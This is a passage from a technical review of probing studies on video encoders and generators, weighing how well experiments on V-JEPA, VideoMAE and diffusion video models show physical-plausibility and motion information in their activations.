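| V-JEPA 2.1 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 15.7 | 94.9 | 81.2 | 15.5 |
| VideoMAE | 76.5 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 92.0 | 69.8 | 16.5 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 62.7 | 47.1 | 19.6 | 91.1 | 56.7 | 14.7 |
| LTX-Video | 43.1 | 17.6 | 7.8 | 84.2 | 35.0 | 9.8 |

When each clip is a single repeated frame, the IntPhys 2 scores fall to around chance or below, so the probes probably did not rely on something visible in any one frame, such as a difference in brightness. But the test is flawed, because a probe trained on moving footage may treat all frozen footage as implausible. This shows most clearly in V-JEPA's multilayer probe, whose score on the minimal pairs drops from 87.3% to exactly zero, most likely because it gave both still clips of every pair the same answer.

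Shuffling has a similar problem, because it removes the order of events but also gives the network jerky footage unlike its training videos. V-JEPA's blocks are two frames long, for instance, so after shuffling, many of them combine frames that weren't consecutive. A lower score could come from the missing order or from the unfamiliar input. Retraining the probe on shuffled clips would help separate the two, much as Zhou and colleagues retrained the TRN. If the retrained probe scored as well as the original did on unshuffled clips, it would not have needed the order.

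A score that stays the same after shuffling is easier to interpret. With an attentive probe, V-JEPA 2.1 scores 60.8% on IntPhys 2 whether the frames are in order or shuffled. The linear probe's score doesn't change either, at 35.3%, but the multilayer probe loses 9.8 points. So the attentive probe can get most of these scenes right from an unordered set of frames. In the ball and brick example, if one frame shows a brick on the path and another shows the ball further along it, a probe could call the clip impossible because those two frames rarely occur together in possible clips. But someone could have put the brick down after the ball passed, which would produce much the same frames without anything impossible happening.

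A probe that ignores order cannot classify both clips correctly. V-JEPA 2.1's score is therefore evidence that its activations separate the possible clips from the impossible ones in this dataset. The activations may also encode the physical rule behind the labels, but the score isn't evidence of that, because the probe could have used any feature that separates the clips.

The probe may have got different scenes right after shuffling, even though the total didn't change. If it failed on eight scenes it had previously got right and succeeded on eight it had got wrong, the standard error of the change would be about 8 points, and a true loss of 15 points would be compatible with the result. The minimal pairs also suggest that shuffling has little effect on V-JEPA 2.1, though. It loses less on them than any other network, and its attentive probe still gets 81.2% of the shuffled pairs right.

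The third control retrains the attentive probes on random labels, mainly to check the scoring. Scores fell to between 7.8% and 19.6% on IntPhys 2 and between 8.8% and 17.0% on the minimal pairs. The low pair scores show that these probes gave both videos in a pair the same answer in roughly two thirds to four fifths of cases. The two videos evidently differ so little that a probe can miss the difference unless its training labels reflect it.

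### How much 51 scenes can tell

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the researchers had drawn a different set of 51 scenes:

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.66 × 0.34 / 51 ) ≈ 0.066

A score of 66% has a standard error of about 6.6 points. Two standard errors either way give a range from 53% to 79%, which contains the attentive-probe scores of all five encoders.

The random seeds add a second source of variation. V-JEPA 2 averages 66.0% on IntPhys 2 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. It got 40 scenes right (78.4%) on the seed used for the controls, and the published average and standard deviation imply that the other two runs got 33 and 28 right. Shuffling the frames lowered the score on the control seed to 28 scenes, the same as the worst run with intact clips. The drop is real for that one probe, but it would be risky to generalize from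 it about how much probes on V-JEPA 2 depend on frame order. The researchers also chose the probes' settings using this seed, and five of the six networks scored higher on it than their average across seeds.

VideoMAE's 7.9-point lead over V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2 is too small to show that VideoMAE is better, because the standard error of the difference is about 9 points if we treat the two scores as independent. Both networks were tested on the same scenes, so comparing them scene by scene would be more precise, but the published tables contain only totals. VideoMAE's lead over LTX-Video is 25.5 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. That would be fairly convincing for a single planned comparison, but it is less convincing as one of the fifteen possible pairwise comparisons among six networks.

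The results on the minimal pairs are much more precise. With 989 pairs, the standard error at 95% accuracy is about 0.7 points, though the true uncertainty is larger because many of the pairs resemble each other. V-JEPA's 12-point lead over LTX-Video is very unlikely to be chance, and its 3.1-point lead over VideoMAE probably isn't either, but the 0.6-point difference between V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 is too small to be meaningful. Attentive probes beat linear probes on these pairs by 33 to 56 points, a reliable difference for every network. The finding that all six networks do better than chance on both sets of clips is also reliable.

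Punzo and colleagues also compared encoders of equal size, about 300 million weights each. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found a significant difference between V-JEPA and VideoMAE on the minimal pairs, and significantly lower scores for a smaller LTX-Video than for several encoders on both sets. Most other differences between families were not significant. These tests use the three seeds as repeated measurements, so they show whether a gap would persist if someone retrained the probes, but provide little evidence about new scenes. LTX-Video's weak result also does not hold for generators in general, because other researchers probed for physical quantities instead of plausibility and found that generators did better.

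A better design would test every scene once. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) uses grouped cross-validation, which divides the clips into five parts and trains five probes, each tested on the part it wasn't trained on. With all 253 scenes of IntPhys 2, the standard error at 66% accuracy would fall to about 3 points.

### What static appearance can explain

Controls such as shuffling exist because video networks have often ignored what happens between frames. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) calls information static if it comes from single frames and dynamic if it requires several. By that definition, V-JEPA 2.1's cue on IntPhys 2 is dynamic even though it doesn't depend on frame order. Earlier networks often relied on static cues. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) gives the example of a network that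 labels a video of someone playing football near a swimming pool as "swimming". *REPAIR* (2019) resampled action datasets so that static cues predicted the labels less well, and every network tested lost accuracy. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) reports that the choice of classes could even change which network performed best.

Ilic (2022), in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, removed all static cues from videos, so that no single frame shows anything useful but the movement of the original clip remains visible. People recognized the actions in these videos about as well as in ordinary footage, and much better than the 11 networks tested. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) still described action classifiers as relying excessively on backgrounds and objects.

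Results are more mixed for encoders trained without labels. In *SemanticMoments*, Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) compared networks' features directly to match a clip with another showing the same movement. V-JEPA 2 found the right clip 98% of the time when only clothing or similar details changed, but 46% of the time when the rendering style changed, for example from realistic to a sketch. VideoMAE scored 98% and 66%. On real footage, with 1,000 candidates per query, V-JEPA 2 was right on 11 of 40 queries and VideoMAE on 7, but 40 queries are too few to rank them.

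Comparing features directly shows what dominates them, but they can also contain information that doesn't dominate. Huberman and colleagues raised V-JEPA 2's average score on the generated clips from 74.4% to 84.4%, without training anything, by adding the variance and skewness of each feature over time to the usual feature average. The activations therefore contained some information about movement that averaging had discarded. The method did not improve V-JEPA 2's score on the real footage.

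A system can also have dynamic information available and fail to use it. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, connected a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 to a language model and asked whether one copy of a clip ran faster than another, slower, or at the same speed. A linear probe got 86.7% right from V-JEPA's features and 83.5% from the features that reached the language model, but the language model's own answers were right only 33.7% of the time, about chance. It had been trained on captions and questions that one can often answer without noticing speed. When Kim and colleagues added altered clips whose correct answers depended on the change, accuracy rose to 92.8% with the same encoder, so the encoder's features cannot explain the original failure.

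*Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) describes a similar effect of the task in basketball videos. Networks trained to recognize three-point shots responded to the player's arms and the release of the ball. Networks of the same family trained to identify the player relied more on static appearance, because it was the easier cue.

V-JEPA 2.1 seems to rely on appearance more than its predecessor, V-JEPA 2. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of ordinary clips with those of a single repeated frame, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.603 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.343 for V-JEPA 2, so a still frame reproduces more of the newer network's features. This fits the finding that shuffling made little difference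 to V-JEPA 2.1's results on IntPhys 2, although Punzo and colleagues tested a version about six times as large. However, cosine similarity is a rough guide. When half of each clip was blanked out, the features of another encoder, VideoPrism, still had a similarity above 0.98 to the originals, but its accuracy at naming actions fell to 2.7%.

Alrasheed and colleagues also played clips backwards. When reversing a kitchen video changed the label a probe gave it, the new label was the opposite action, such as "close" for "open", in 81% of cases for V-JEPA 2.1, 77% for V-JEPA 2, 61% for VideoMAEv2 and 43% for VideoPrism. V-JEPA 2.1's activations therefore carry information about the direction of time, even though its probes did not need frame order on IntPhys 2.

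## Where V-JEPA 2 encodes motion and physical plausibility

A high probe score shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not how the network organizes it. Psychologists disagree about whether people judge physical events with one general simulator in the head or with many separate rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Sonia Joseph and colleagues asked the same question about V-JEPA 2 and concluded that the network looks more like a collection of rules. Many of their measurements are informative, but the conclusion relies heavily on comparing probe weights, which can't support it.

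### Simulators and rules of thumb

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the programs that move objects in video games. Such a program stores the state of every object, including its position and velocity, and repeatedly applies a rule to compute the state a moment later. In one experiment, people judged whether a tower of blocks would fall and in which direction. Their model simulated each tower repeatedly with slightly different block positions, to allow for imperfect eyesight. It fitted people's answers in five tasks. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends the idea to liquids.

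On the other view, people learn rules from experience and apply them to similar scenes. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* gives the example of someone who sees a half-supported cup fall from a table and then expects a half-supported plate to fall too. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, accept that people sometimes simulate, but argue that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning. They point out that people are very bad at drawing the path of a pendulum bob after its string is cut but much more accurate at placing a bucket to catch it, even though a single simulator should serve equally well for both tasks.

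Davis and Marcus also complain that recent experiments on people rely almost entirely on participants' answers, which different mechanisms could produce. Researchers studying a network can also inspect its intermediate numbers. Joseph and colleagues reasoned that a simulator would store a quantity such as direction of motion compactly and reuse it for every judgment that depends on it, whereas a system using rules of thumb could have separate features for each judgment.

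These predictions may not hold, because a simulator could keep many copies of each quantity, and Davis and Marcus note that some simulation theories describe only what people compute, not how. In addition, Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2's encoder, which receives the whole clip, including whatever happens after a ball goes behind a screen. The predictor is the part that infers missing or future content, as a simulator would.

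### A jump a third of the way through

Joseph and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips, using features averaged over all tokens. In all three, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, then rose to about 85–95% roughly a third of the way through the network (around layer 8 in the 24-layer version). They call this stretch the "Physics Emergence Zone". The rise came at the same depth for permanence, shape constancy and continuity. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar transition, but its smaller versions did not do so reliably.

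From the jump onward, a weighted sum of averaged features can separate possible clips from impossible ones, although the jump adds no information about the clip. Accuracy was highest in the middle third of the network and fell towards the output. On IntPhys 2, Punzo and colleagues also found accuracy near chance a quarter of the way through V-JEPA 2, but it peaked later in the network. The early transition therefore seems to hold across two sets of clips, while the best layer to probe varies.

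As a second check, Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer of the encoder and measured its surprise on IntPhys clips. Features from the middle layers again gave the best results. Even layer 0 did well, which they attribute to the predictor itself learning from the features. The check therefore resembles a very powerful probe, and the encoder accounts for only part of the performance.

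A jump in accuracy could simply be what happens to any task at that depth, so the researchers probed for other things as well:

| Task | Jump at one third? |
|---|---|
| Possible or impossible IntPhys clip | yes |
| Frames in order or shuffled | yes |
| Number of objects in CLEVRER, a set of computer-drawn collision videos | no |
| Object class in ImageNet, a set of photographs | no |
| Action class in Something-Something | no |

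Joseph and colleagues conclude that the transition is specific to tasks that require coherence over time. Something-Something does not fit this conclusion well, because accuracy on it rises gradually even though shuffling the frames greatly reduced the TRN's accuracy. Perhaps the rise is gradual because different classes among the 174 depend on features from different layers.

The two tasks that show the jump both involve abrupt changes. Objects leap from place to place when frames are out of order, and some IntPhys objects vanish or change shape. A probe that detected abrupt changes could do well on both tasks without any knowledge of which events are possible. Some IntPhys violations happen behind a screen, where no leap is visible, so separate scores for visible and hidden violations would help settle whether the probe relies on abrupt changes. The researchers break their results down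 only by the kind of violation.

### Speed before direction

To probe for exact quantities, Joseph and colleagues generated 392 overhead videos of a ball rolling across a floor in eight directions and at seven speeds. Each video lasts 16 frames, or about two thirds of a second. The direction probes predicted the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle, since 359° and 1° are far apart as numbers but almost the same direction.

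Speed was decodable from the earliest layers, while direction became reliably decodable only at the one-third transition. One plausible reason is that averaging affects them differently. The amount of change in each patch gives some indication of speed wherever the ball is, and averaging preserves it. For direction to be decodable after averaging, the network has to compare where the ball was with where it went and encode the result the same way across the whole picture.

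Probes on individual tokens support this explanation. In early layers, no single token had enough information to decode the direction, although probes on the average of all tokens did moderately well. Between layers 7 and 8, direction suddenly became decodable from individual tokens. Probes trained on one half of the picture also began to work on the other half.

Static position could explain part of the direction score. The ball started at a random point within two metres of the centre along each axis, so a ball rolling right spent more of its time on the right. Given the published speeds, a probe that used only the ball's average position would reach an R² of roughly 0.34. Joseph and colleagues report 0.97 in one experiment, so the network must encode much more about direction than average position provides.

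Their result for acceleration is weaker. Its size was decodable as early as speed, and they infer that the network doesn't derive acceleration from velocity as a physics engine would. But in all 280 acceleration videos the ball started from rest and sped up steadily. Its speed after t seconds is then

v = at

At any given moment, speed is proportional to acceleration, so a probe that had learned to detect only speed would appear to detect acceleration too. Testing balls with different starting speeds would distinguish the two. The prediction about physics engines is also doubtful, because they usually work in the other direction, computing acceleration from forces and then using it to update velocity.

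The direction result also holds in scenes with several objects, though less clearly. On CLEVRER, probes for each of 48 kinds of object showed the same transition, but the axis on the velocity plots ends at an R² of about 0.35. Tracking one object among several is evidently much harder than tracking a single ball.

### Angles between subspaces

Direction and plausibility become decodable at the same depth, so the network might be using one to compute the other. Joseph and colleagues compared the weights of the two sets of probes to look for shared features.

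The weights of a linear probe on the 24-layer V-JEPA 2 are 1,024 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space of 1,024 dimensions. All the weighted sums of several arrows form a subspace, just as two arrows lying on a table define the tabletop. The first principal angle between subspaces A and B is the smallest angle between an arrow in A and an arrow in B. Each later principal angle is the smallest angle between arrows perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace, until one subspace has no dimensions left. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular arrows of length one that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles θᵢ are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B.

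The overlap is the fraction of B that lies within A:

overlap = Σᵢ cos²θᵢ / dim(B)

The overlap between subspaces A and B is 1 if A contains all of B, and 0 if the two are at right angles. In most layers, the average angle between the plausibility and direction subspaces was 69° to 75°, with an overlap of 7–13%. For plausibility and speed, the angle was 80° to 83°, and the overlap was about 3% or less.

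Random subspaces also overlap. Take an arrow of length one that points in a random direction in d dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to one, and no coordinate is special, so each averages 1/d. A subspace of k dimensions therefore captures an average of k/d. The appendix gives the number of dimensions at every layer, so we can compare the measured overlap with this expectation:

| Layer | Subspace compared with plausibility | Dimensions | Expected overlap (%) | Measured overlap (%) | Average angle |
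|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | direction | 136 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 69.1° |
| 8 | speed | 28 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 80.7° |
| 10 | direction | 66 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 75.2° |
| 17 | direction | 128 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 68.9° |
| 23 | direction | 400 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 51.5° |

The measured overlaps of plausibility with direction and speed are almost exactly what would be expected by chance. Plausibility appears closer to direction than to speed only because the direction subspace has more dimensions. Joseph and colleagues make this comparison and conclude that it rules out both reuse of direction and a shared underlying variable.

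### Why probe weights can mislead

A probe's weights show how to extract a signal, which is different from where the signal is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difference for brain recordings, where a surgeon who trusted the weights might cut in the wrong place. Suppose that there are two features:

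x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The best probe subtracts the second feature from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when the signal goes up by one, only the first feature changes, so the signal's direction is (1, 0). The probe gives the second feature a large weight because that feature helps cancel the noise, even though it contains no signal.

Haufe and colleagues show how to convert the weights w of a single linear probe into the signal's direction a:

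a = Σₓ w / var(ŝ)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and ŝ is the probe's output. If the signal and the noise are independent and each has variance 1, the rows of Σₓ are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying Σₓ by (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), as expected.

If the noise in a second set of clips pushes the two features in opposite directions, so that x₂ = −noise, the best weights become (1, 1). These are at right angles to the first weights, so the overlap is zero, but both probes extract the same signal and the conversion gives (1, 0) for both. Joseph and colleagues compared their direction and plausibility probes without this conversion, although they trained the first on rolling balls and the second on IntPhys scenes, which differ in nearly everything that counts as noise.

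The overlap also doesn't account for how much each feature varies. An overlap of 13% means that 0.13 of a plausibility probe's squared weights lies in the direction subspace and 0.87 outside it. Suppose the two parts are uncorrelated and the activations' standard deviation is ten times as large inside the subspace as outside. The inside part would then contribute 0.13 × 100 = 13 to the variance of the probe's output, compared with 0.87 from the rest, or about 94% of the total.

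A more basic problem would remain even if the conversion were correct. A simulator could use a ball's direction to predict where it will come out from behind a screen, then judge whether the event is plausible by comparing the prediction with what happens. That judgment depends on the mismatch, and an event is no more likely to be impossible when the ball moves left than when it moves right. The features for direction and plausibility could therefore be unrelated even though the simulator used direction to compute plausibility.

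One could test for reuse by removing the direction information at the transition and checking whether a plausibility probe at a later layer does worse. Joseph and colleagues did not report that experiment, but they did change the network in another way.

### Suppressing nearby attention

Some attention heads in the transition layers attend mostly to tokens that are close in space and time, while others attend to more distant ones. The researchers suppressed nearby attention in these layers by setting its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. They measured spatial distance (s) in patches and temporal distance (t) in two-frame steps, so "s up to 3" removes attention to everything within three patches.

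| Attention removed | Direction, R² | IntPhys (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| s up to 3 | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| s up to 7 | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| t up to 1 | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| t up to 3 | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| s up to 3 and t up to 1 | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that plausibility and direction depend on the same local attention, even though they have separate features. However, each loses the most under a different setting. The plausibility probe falls to chance when t is raised to 3, while direction is still quite easy to read, at 0.83. Under the combined setting, direction is almost unreadable, but the plausibility probe is still 61.7% accurate.

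This pattern is better evidence for separate features than the angles are. Adding the time restriction to "s up to 3" lowers the direction score from 0.95 to 0.14, but the plausibility score only from 67.2% to 61.7%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 360 clips, which would give each a standard error of about 2.5 points, so some of that drop could be noise. The plausibility probe apparently doesn't depend on direction in the form that the direction probe reads, but direction may still be present in another form. Retraining the probes after each suppression could test this.

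The setting that lowers the plausibility score most is also only loosely "local". A clip has eight time steps, and removing attention at distances up to 3 blocks 44 of the 64 possible pairs of steps. A token in the middle of the clip can then draw only on the first or the last step. Removing attention only within the same step and between immediate neighbours blocks 22 pairs and lowers the plausibility probe's score by less than two points. Performance on IntPhys seems to depend on attention across a moderate stretch of time, which makes sense for a test of objects that vanish and change.

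The suppression barely changes ImageNet accuracy in most rows, so it doesn't disable the whole network. But each ImageNet clip is one still picture repeated at every time step, so blocking some of the steps removes little information. Counting objects in a video would be a harder control. The published comparison covers only the transition layers, so suppressing the same attention in other layers would show whether the effect is specific to them.

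### Dozens of dimensions for one angle

In layer 8, many units respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and their responses vary as a smooth wave as the direction changes. Together, their preferred directions cover the full circle, and the researchers note a similar arrangement in the visual cortex of primates. If every unit followed such a wave exactly, all their responses would lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, however many units there were, because two numbers, the sine and cosine, are enough to specify an angle.

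When Joseph and colleagues altered only that plane, the direction a probe decoded did not effectively change. They therefore counted the dimensions that carry direction by training a probe, removing the dimensions it used from the activations, and repeating this on the remainder until the probes approached chance. The main text reports about 40 to 50 features for direction in the transition layers and about 20 for plausibility. The appendix, which uses partly different stopping rules, reports 136 dimensions for direction and 15 for plausibility in layer 8.

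This procedure can count one dimension more than once, because it removes a probe's weights and not the signal's direction. Take the two features from before, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise. Removing the weights (1, −1) leaves only the sum of the features:

x₁ + x₂ = signal + 2 × noise

If signal and noise have equal variance, a second probe can still predict the signal with an R² of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The stopping threshold for direction in the appendix is an R² of 0.1, so the method would count a second probe even for a signal that lies along a single dimension. The published counts may therefore be too high.

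For the steering experiment, the researchers trained a sequence of direction probes on 240 videos and kept 103 others for testing. They changed the layer-8 activations of the test videos so that the steering probes would all read 90°, whichever way the ball was rolling. A separate probe, trained only on the test videos, then read the direction from the changed activations. Without steering, its readings were 82.9° from the target on average. Steering along the dimensions of one to five probes left the error above 50°, while using 20 probes, or 40 dimensions, reduced it to 11.9°.

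The main text reports an error below 0.5°, but that figure probably comes from the steering probes, and the method chooses the new activations to make those probes give the target angle. The 11.9° error from a separate probe is the fairer measure.

The need for so many dimensions suggests that the network stores the direction of motion redundantly. If 50 features each hold a copy of the same number, and a probe averages them, changing one copy moves the probe's reading only 2% as much as changing all 50. Joseph and colleagues contrast this with language models, in which researchers have controlled even complex behaviour, such as refusing a request, through a single direction in the activations. But those experiments measured success by the model's behaviour, while this one used only a probe reading the edited layer, so an edit could succeed without affecting the rest of V-JEPA 2.

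The experiment therefore shows that editing V-JEPA 2's activations can change the direction that probes decode, but not that the model uses this information. Testing that would require running the edited activations through the remaining layers and the predictor, then checking whether the predicted features shift as if the ball were rolling the other way.

### Eight symbols and 48 clips

The choice of quantities to probe for limits what these experiments can find. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) looked for structure in V-JEPA 2 without specifying any quantity in advance. A small program compressed each token from the encoder's output and assigned it the closest of eight learned symbols, without receiving the action labels. Liu then compared the most common symbol in clips of different actions. Archery and bowling represented different grasps, kite flying and high jumping represented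 different object shapes, and marching and archery represented different rhythms of movement.

The same symbol was the most common in all five actions. Every archery clip, about 90% of the bowling clips and 70% of the marching clips received it. Liu reports a p-value of 0.000119 both for archery against bowling and for kites against high jumps, and takes this as evidence that the encoder contains physically structured information.

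With about ten clips per action, 10% is one clip. We can reproduce the reported p-value exactly by assuming ten clips per action, counting each clip 16 times, and applying the usual correction for small tables. If each clip is counted once, a single unusual clip is no evidence of a difference, because it has to belong to one action or the other. For marching against archery, three of the twenty clips received a different symbol, and all three showed marching. Chance would put three such clips in the same action about 21% of the time. Liu acknowledges that the tests treat parts of one clip as independent observations, and that the effective sample size is closer to the number of clips.

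Even a real difference between archery and bowling would not have isolated a physical quantity. As Liu points out, their surroundings also differ, since archery is outdoors and bowling is in a bowling lane.

Liu interprets the dominant symbol as a sign that V-JEPA 2 has learned physical structure common to all the actions. It could equally come from background patches, which are plentiful in every clip, or from having only eight symbols. Joseph and colleagues predicted a ball's direction from the same size of V-JEPA 2 with an R² of 0.97, so the encoder separates some movements well. Their probes were trained on the true directions and used an intermediate layer, whereas Liu grouped tokens from the final output by overall similarity. If a quantity accounts for little of the variation between tokens, a probe can still find it easily, but it may have almost no effect on which symbol is closest.

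## Reading physical quantities inside video generators

An encoder such as V-JEPA 2 takes in a finished clip, so researchers can show it any labeled video and save the activations. A video generator starts from noise and produces a clip through a series of half-finished versions, and a probe could read the activations at each stage. But nobody knows in advance whether a cup in the generated video will fall, hover or turn into a bowl, so someone has to label the result afterwards. IntPhys clips come with exact labels, but the generator didn't make them, so it has no half-finished versions to probe.

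### Adding noise or running the sampler backwards

The simpler remedy copies what happens in training. The researcher compresses a real clip into a latent Z₁, mixes in random noise ε and runs the network once on the mixture. One common recipe is

Z_t = t·Z₁ + (1 − t)·ε

where t goes from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip). The network has seen mixtures like this throughout its training, so they are familiar input, but the noise hides part of the clip.

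The other remedy reconstructs a history for the clip. Many generators can work deterministically, so that the starting noise fixes everything that follows. At each moment the network computes a velocity v, the direction and rate at which the latent should change, and the latent follows the equation

dZ/dt = v(Z, t)

from t = 0 to t = 1. A program approximates this curve with short straight steps of length h, which is known as Euler's method:

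Z(t + h) = Z(t) + h·v(Z(t), t)

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, start from the latent of a real clip and take the steps backwards:

Z(t − h) = Z(t) − h·v(Z(t), t)

To undo a forward step exactly, reverse sampling would need the velocity at the earlier point, which is not yet known. Solving for that point would take about ten times as much computation, so Esmati and colleagues use the velocity at the later point instead.

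Suppose a latent is a single number, v(Z, t) = Z + t, and the clean latent is 2. The velocity at t = 1 is then 3, and one reverse step of 0.1 gives 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. The true value at t = 0.9 is 1.719. Two steps of 0.05 give 1.85 and then 1.71, which roughly halves the error. In a real generator, the accumulated error also shrinks in proportion to step length.

Esmati and colleagues object to added noise because a deterministic sampler has only one starting noise for each clip, so a random ε almost certainly takes the network off the path that leads to that clip. This is true, but added noise does hide much of the clip, whereas a reversed latent still contains nearly all of it, even when it looks like pure noise. Running the sampler forwards again from the recovered noise reproduces the original video with only minor flaws. Decoding physics from a reversed latent at a "high noise level"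 therefore doesn't show that the network can work with little information.

### Human ratings of generated videos

Tang, Zhong and Ding (*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, 2026) added noise to about 4,500 videos made by text-to-video generators and ran them through CogVideoX-2B. Human raters had judged how well each video followed physical common sense, and linear probes on the network's activations were trained to predict whether each rating was good or bad. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen good video above a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best probe, a third of the way through the network, reached 0.638 at the highest of three noise levels, compared with 0.537 for the same kind of probe on the noised latent itself.

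Some of the probes' performance could have come from recognizing which generator made a video, since the activations cluster strongly by generator and some generators handle physics better than others. Tang and colleagues therefore also trained and tested probes on one generator's videos at a time. The AUC ranged from 0.534 for Pika to 0.712 for LaVie. When they trained a probe on one generator's videos and tested it on another's, the AUC averaged only 0.538. The probes seem to have learned mostly how a particular generator goes wrong, because a general sense of what is possible should have transferred better.

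They also trained a much larger probe, with an attention layer and at least half a million weights, to choose between videos while the generator was still making them. Its AUC was 0.66 to 0.68. The program started four versions of each video and dropped three before they were finished. With CogVideoX-2B, the remaining versions scored 0.515 on a physics benchmark, compared with 0.490 when the program dropped versions at random. With the larger generator Wan 2.1, the probe gave the kept and dropped versions almost the same scores, so its choices were probably close to random.

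Researchers can also use a generator to judge videos without a probe. *LikePhys* compares the generator's denoising error on matched pairs of valid and impossible videos, much as researchers compare V-JEPA's surprise. Tang and colleagues tried this on their rated videos and got AUCs between 0.488 and 0.627 for three generators. The method was at a disadvantage in this test because the videos had no matched partners to cancel out the effect of a busy scene.

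### Plausibility along the reversed path

Esmati and colleagues ran three video generators (WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B) in reverse on IntPhys and InfLevel clips, using 100 steps. At every transformer block, they averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe to label single clips as possible or impossible. Halfway along the reverse path, probes on WAN-1.3B were 81.27% accurate, versus 71.36% for probes on the 24-layer V-JEPA 2. Probes on all three generators were more accurate than those on the four encoders tested, including VideoMAE. Probes on the clean latent alone were 50% accurate.

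These figures are averages over all the blocks of a network, which puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage because its early layers are near chance on IntPhys. Joseph and colleagues got about 85–95% from its later layers, and WAN's best block reached 88.90%. Comparing the best layers might therefore show a much smaller gap, or none.

The 50% does not support Esmati and colleagues' conclusion that the latent "carries no physical signal on its own". The latent is the generator's only source of information about the clip, so it must contain whatever the probes later find, and the generator's computation only makes plausibility easier to read.

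It is less clear how much of that computation takes place in a single pass. Halfway through a 100-step reversal, the latent has already been through the network 50 times, changing a little each time, whereas a probe on V-JEPA 2 reads the result of one pass. Esmati and colleagues report scores for the clean latent but not for the half-reversed one, so plausibility might already be readable in the input to the final pass. The probes did much worse near the clean end of the path, where the latent has been through the network only once or a few times, which fits this possibility. But a generator also has little left to do when its input is almost clean, and that could explain the same result.

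The best blocks were fairly deep in each network (block 22 of 30 in WAN, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX). At every stage of the path except the clean end, the best block scored above 76%.

To test whether the activations contain more than a yes or no, Esmati and colleagues used computer-drawn clips of a ball flying in an arc. They trained linear regressions to predict the ball's starting position and velocity. R² for position was at least 0.99 in all three generators, and R² for velocity was 0.88 in WAN and about 0.99 in the other two. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE did about as well. The starting position is visible in the first frame, so a score for the latent alone would have been useful, but they don't report one.

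They suggest that WAN did best on plausibility because its activations are narrower (1,536 numbers per token, compared with 1,920 and 2,048), which forces it to drop fine texture and keep the broad movement. The evidence comes from three networks that also differ in other ways. LTX, which has the widest activations, did best of the three on the harder IntPhys 2 clips.

### What happens with 20 steps

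When Esmati and colleagues reversed the clips through WAN in 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57, although the recovered noise still reproduced the videos with only mild loss of quality. At 40 steps, most of the lost accuracy returned. They conclude that the physical information is a property of the exact path, and that a coarse reversal follows a different path even if it ends in nearly the right place.

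As a check, they repeated the 20-step reversal with Heun's method, which follows the curve more closely, and accuracy partly recovered. But Heun's method computes the velocity twice per step, so 20 of its steps take about as many passes through the network as 40 Euler steps, which had also restored most of the accuracy. The recovery could therefore come from the more accurate path or from the extra passes. Probing the reversed latents themselves at 20, 40 and 100 steps would help separate the two explanations.

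A coarse reversal may also produce latents unlike those the network was trained on. Adding noise avoids that problem, although the resulting latents are completely off the path. Probes on noised latents still do very well on some physical quantities, which suggests that following the exact path is not always essential.

### Readable blocks and influential blocks

Esmati and colleagues also tested which blocks affect the video that a generator produces. They took 180 plausible clips, regenerated each one from its recovered noise, and then did so again while adding random noise to the output h of one block:

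h̃ = h + 0.5·σ(h)·ε

Here σ(h) is the spread of the activations within each token, which keeps the disturbance the same size relative to the activations in every block. They ran each resulting video backwards through the generator and measured how much more strongly the probes classified it as impossible.

In WAN, disturbing blocks 3 to 5 had the largest effect, but probes scored highest at block 22. CogVideoX was also most sensitive in its earliest blocks. LTX was more sensitive in its early and late blocks than in its middle ones. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will have the most effect.

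The test doesn't show that blocks 3 to 5 handle physics. Noise in an early block passes through every later block and can spoil anything in the picture, including textures and outlines. The probes were trained on clean clips, so they might label a smeared video impossible just because it differs from those clips. Measuring something unrelated to physics, such as whether the objects are still recognizable, would show whether the early blocks matter more for physics than for everything else.

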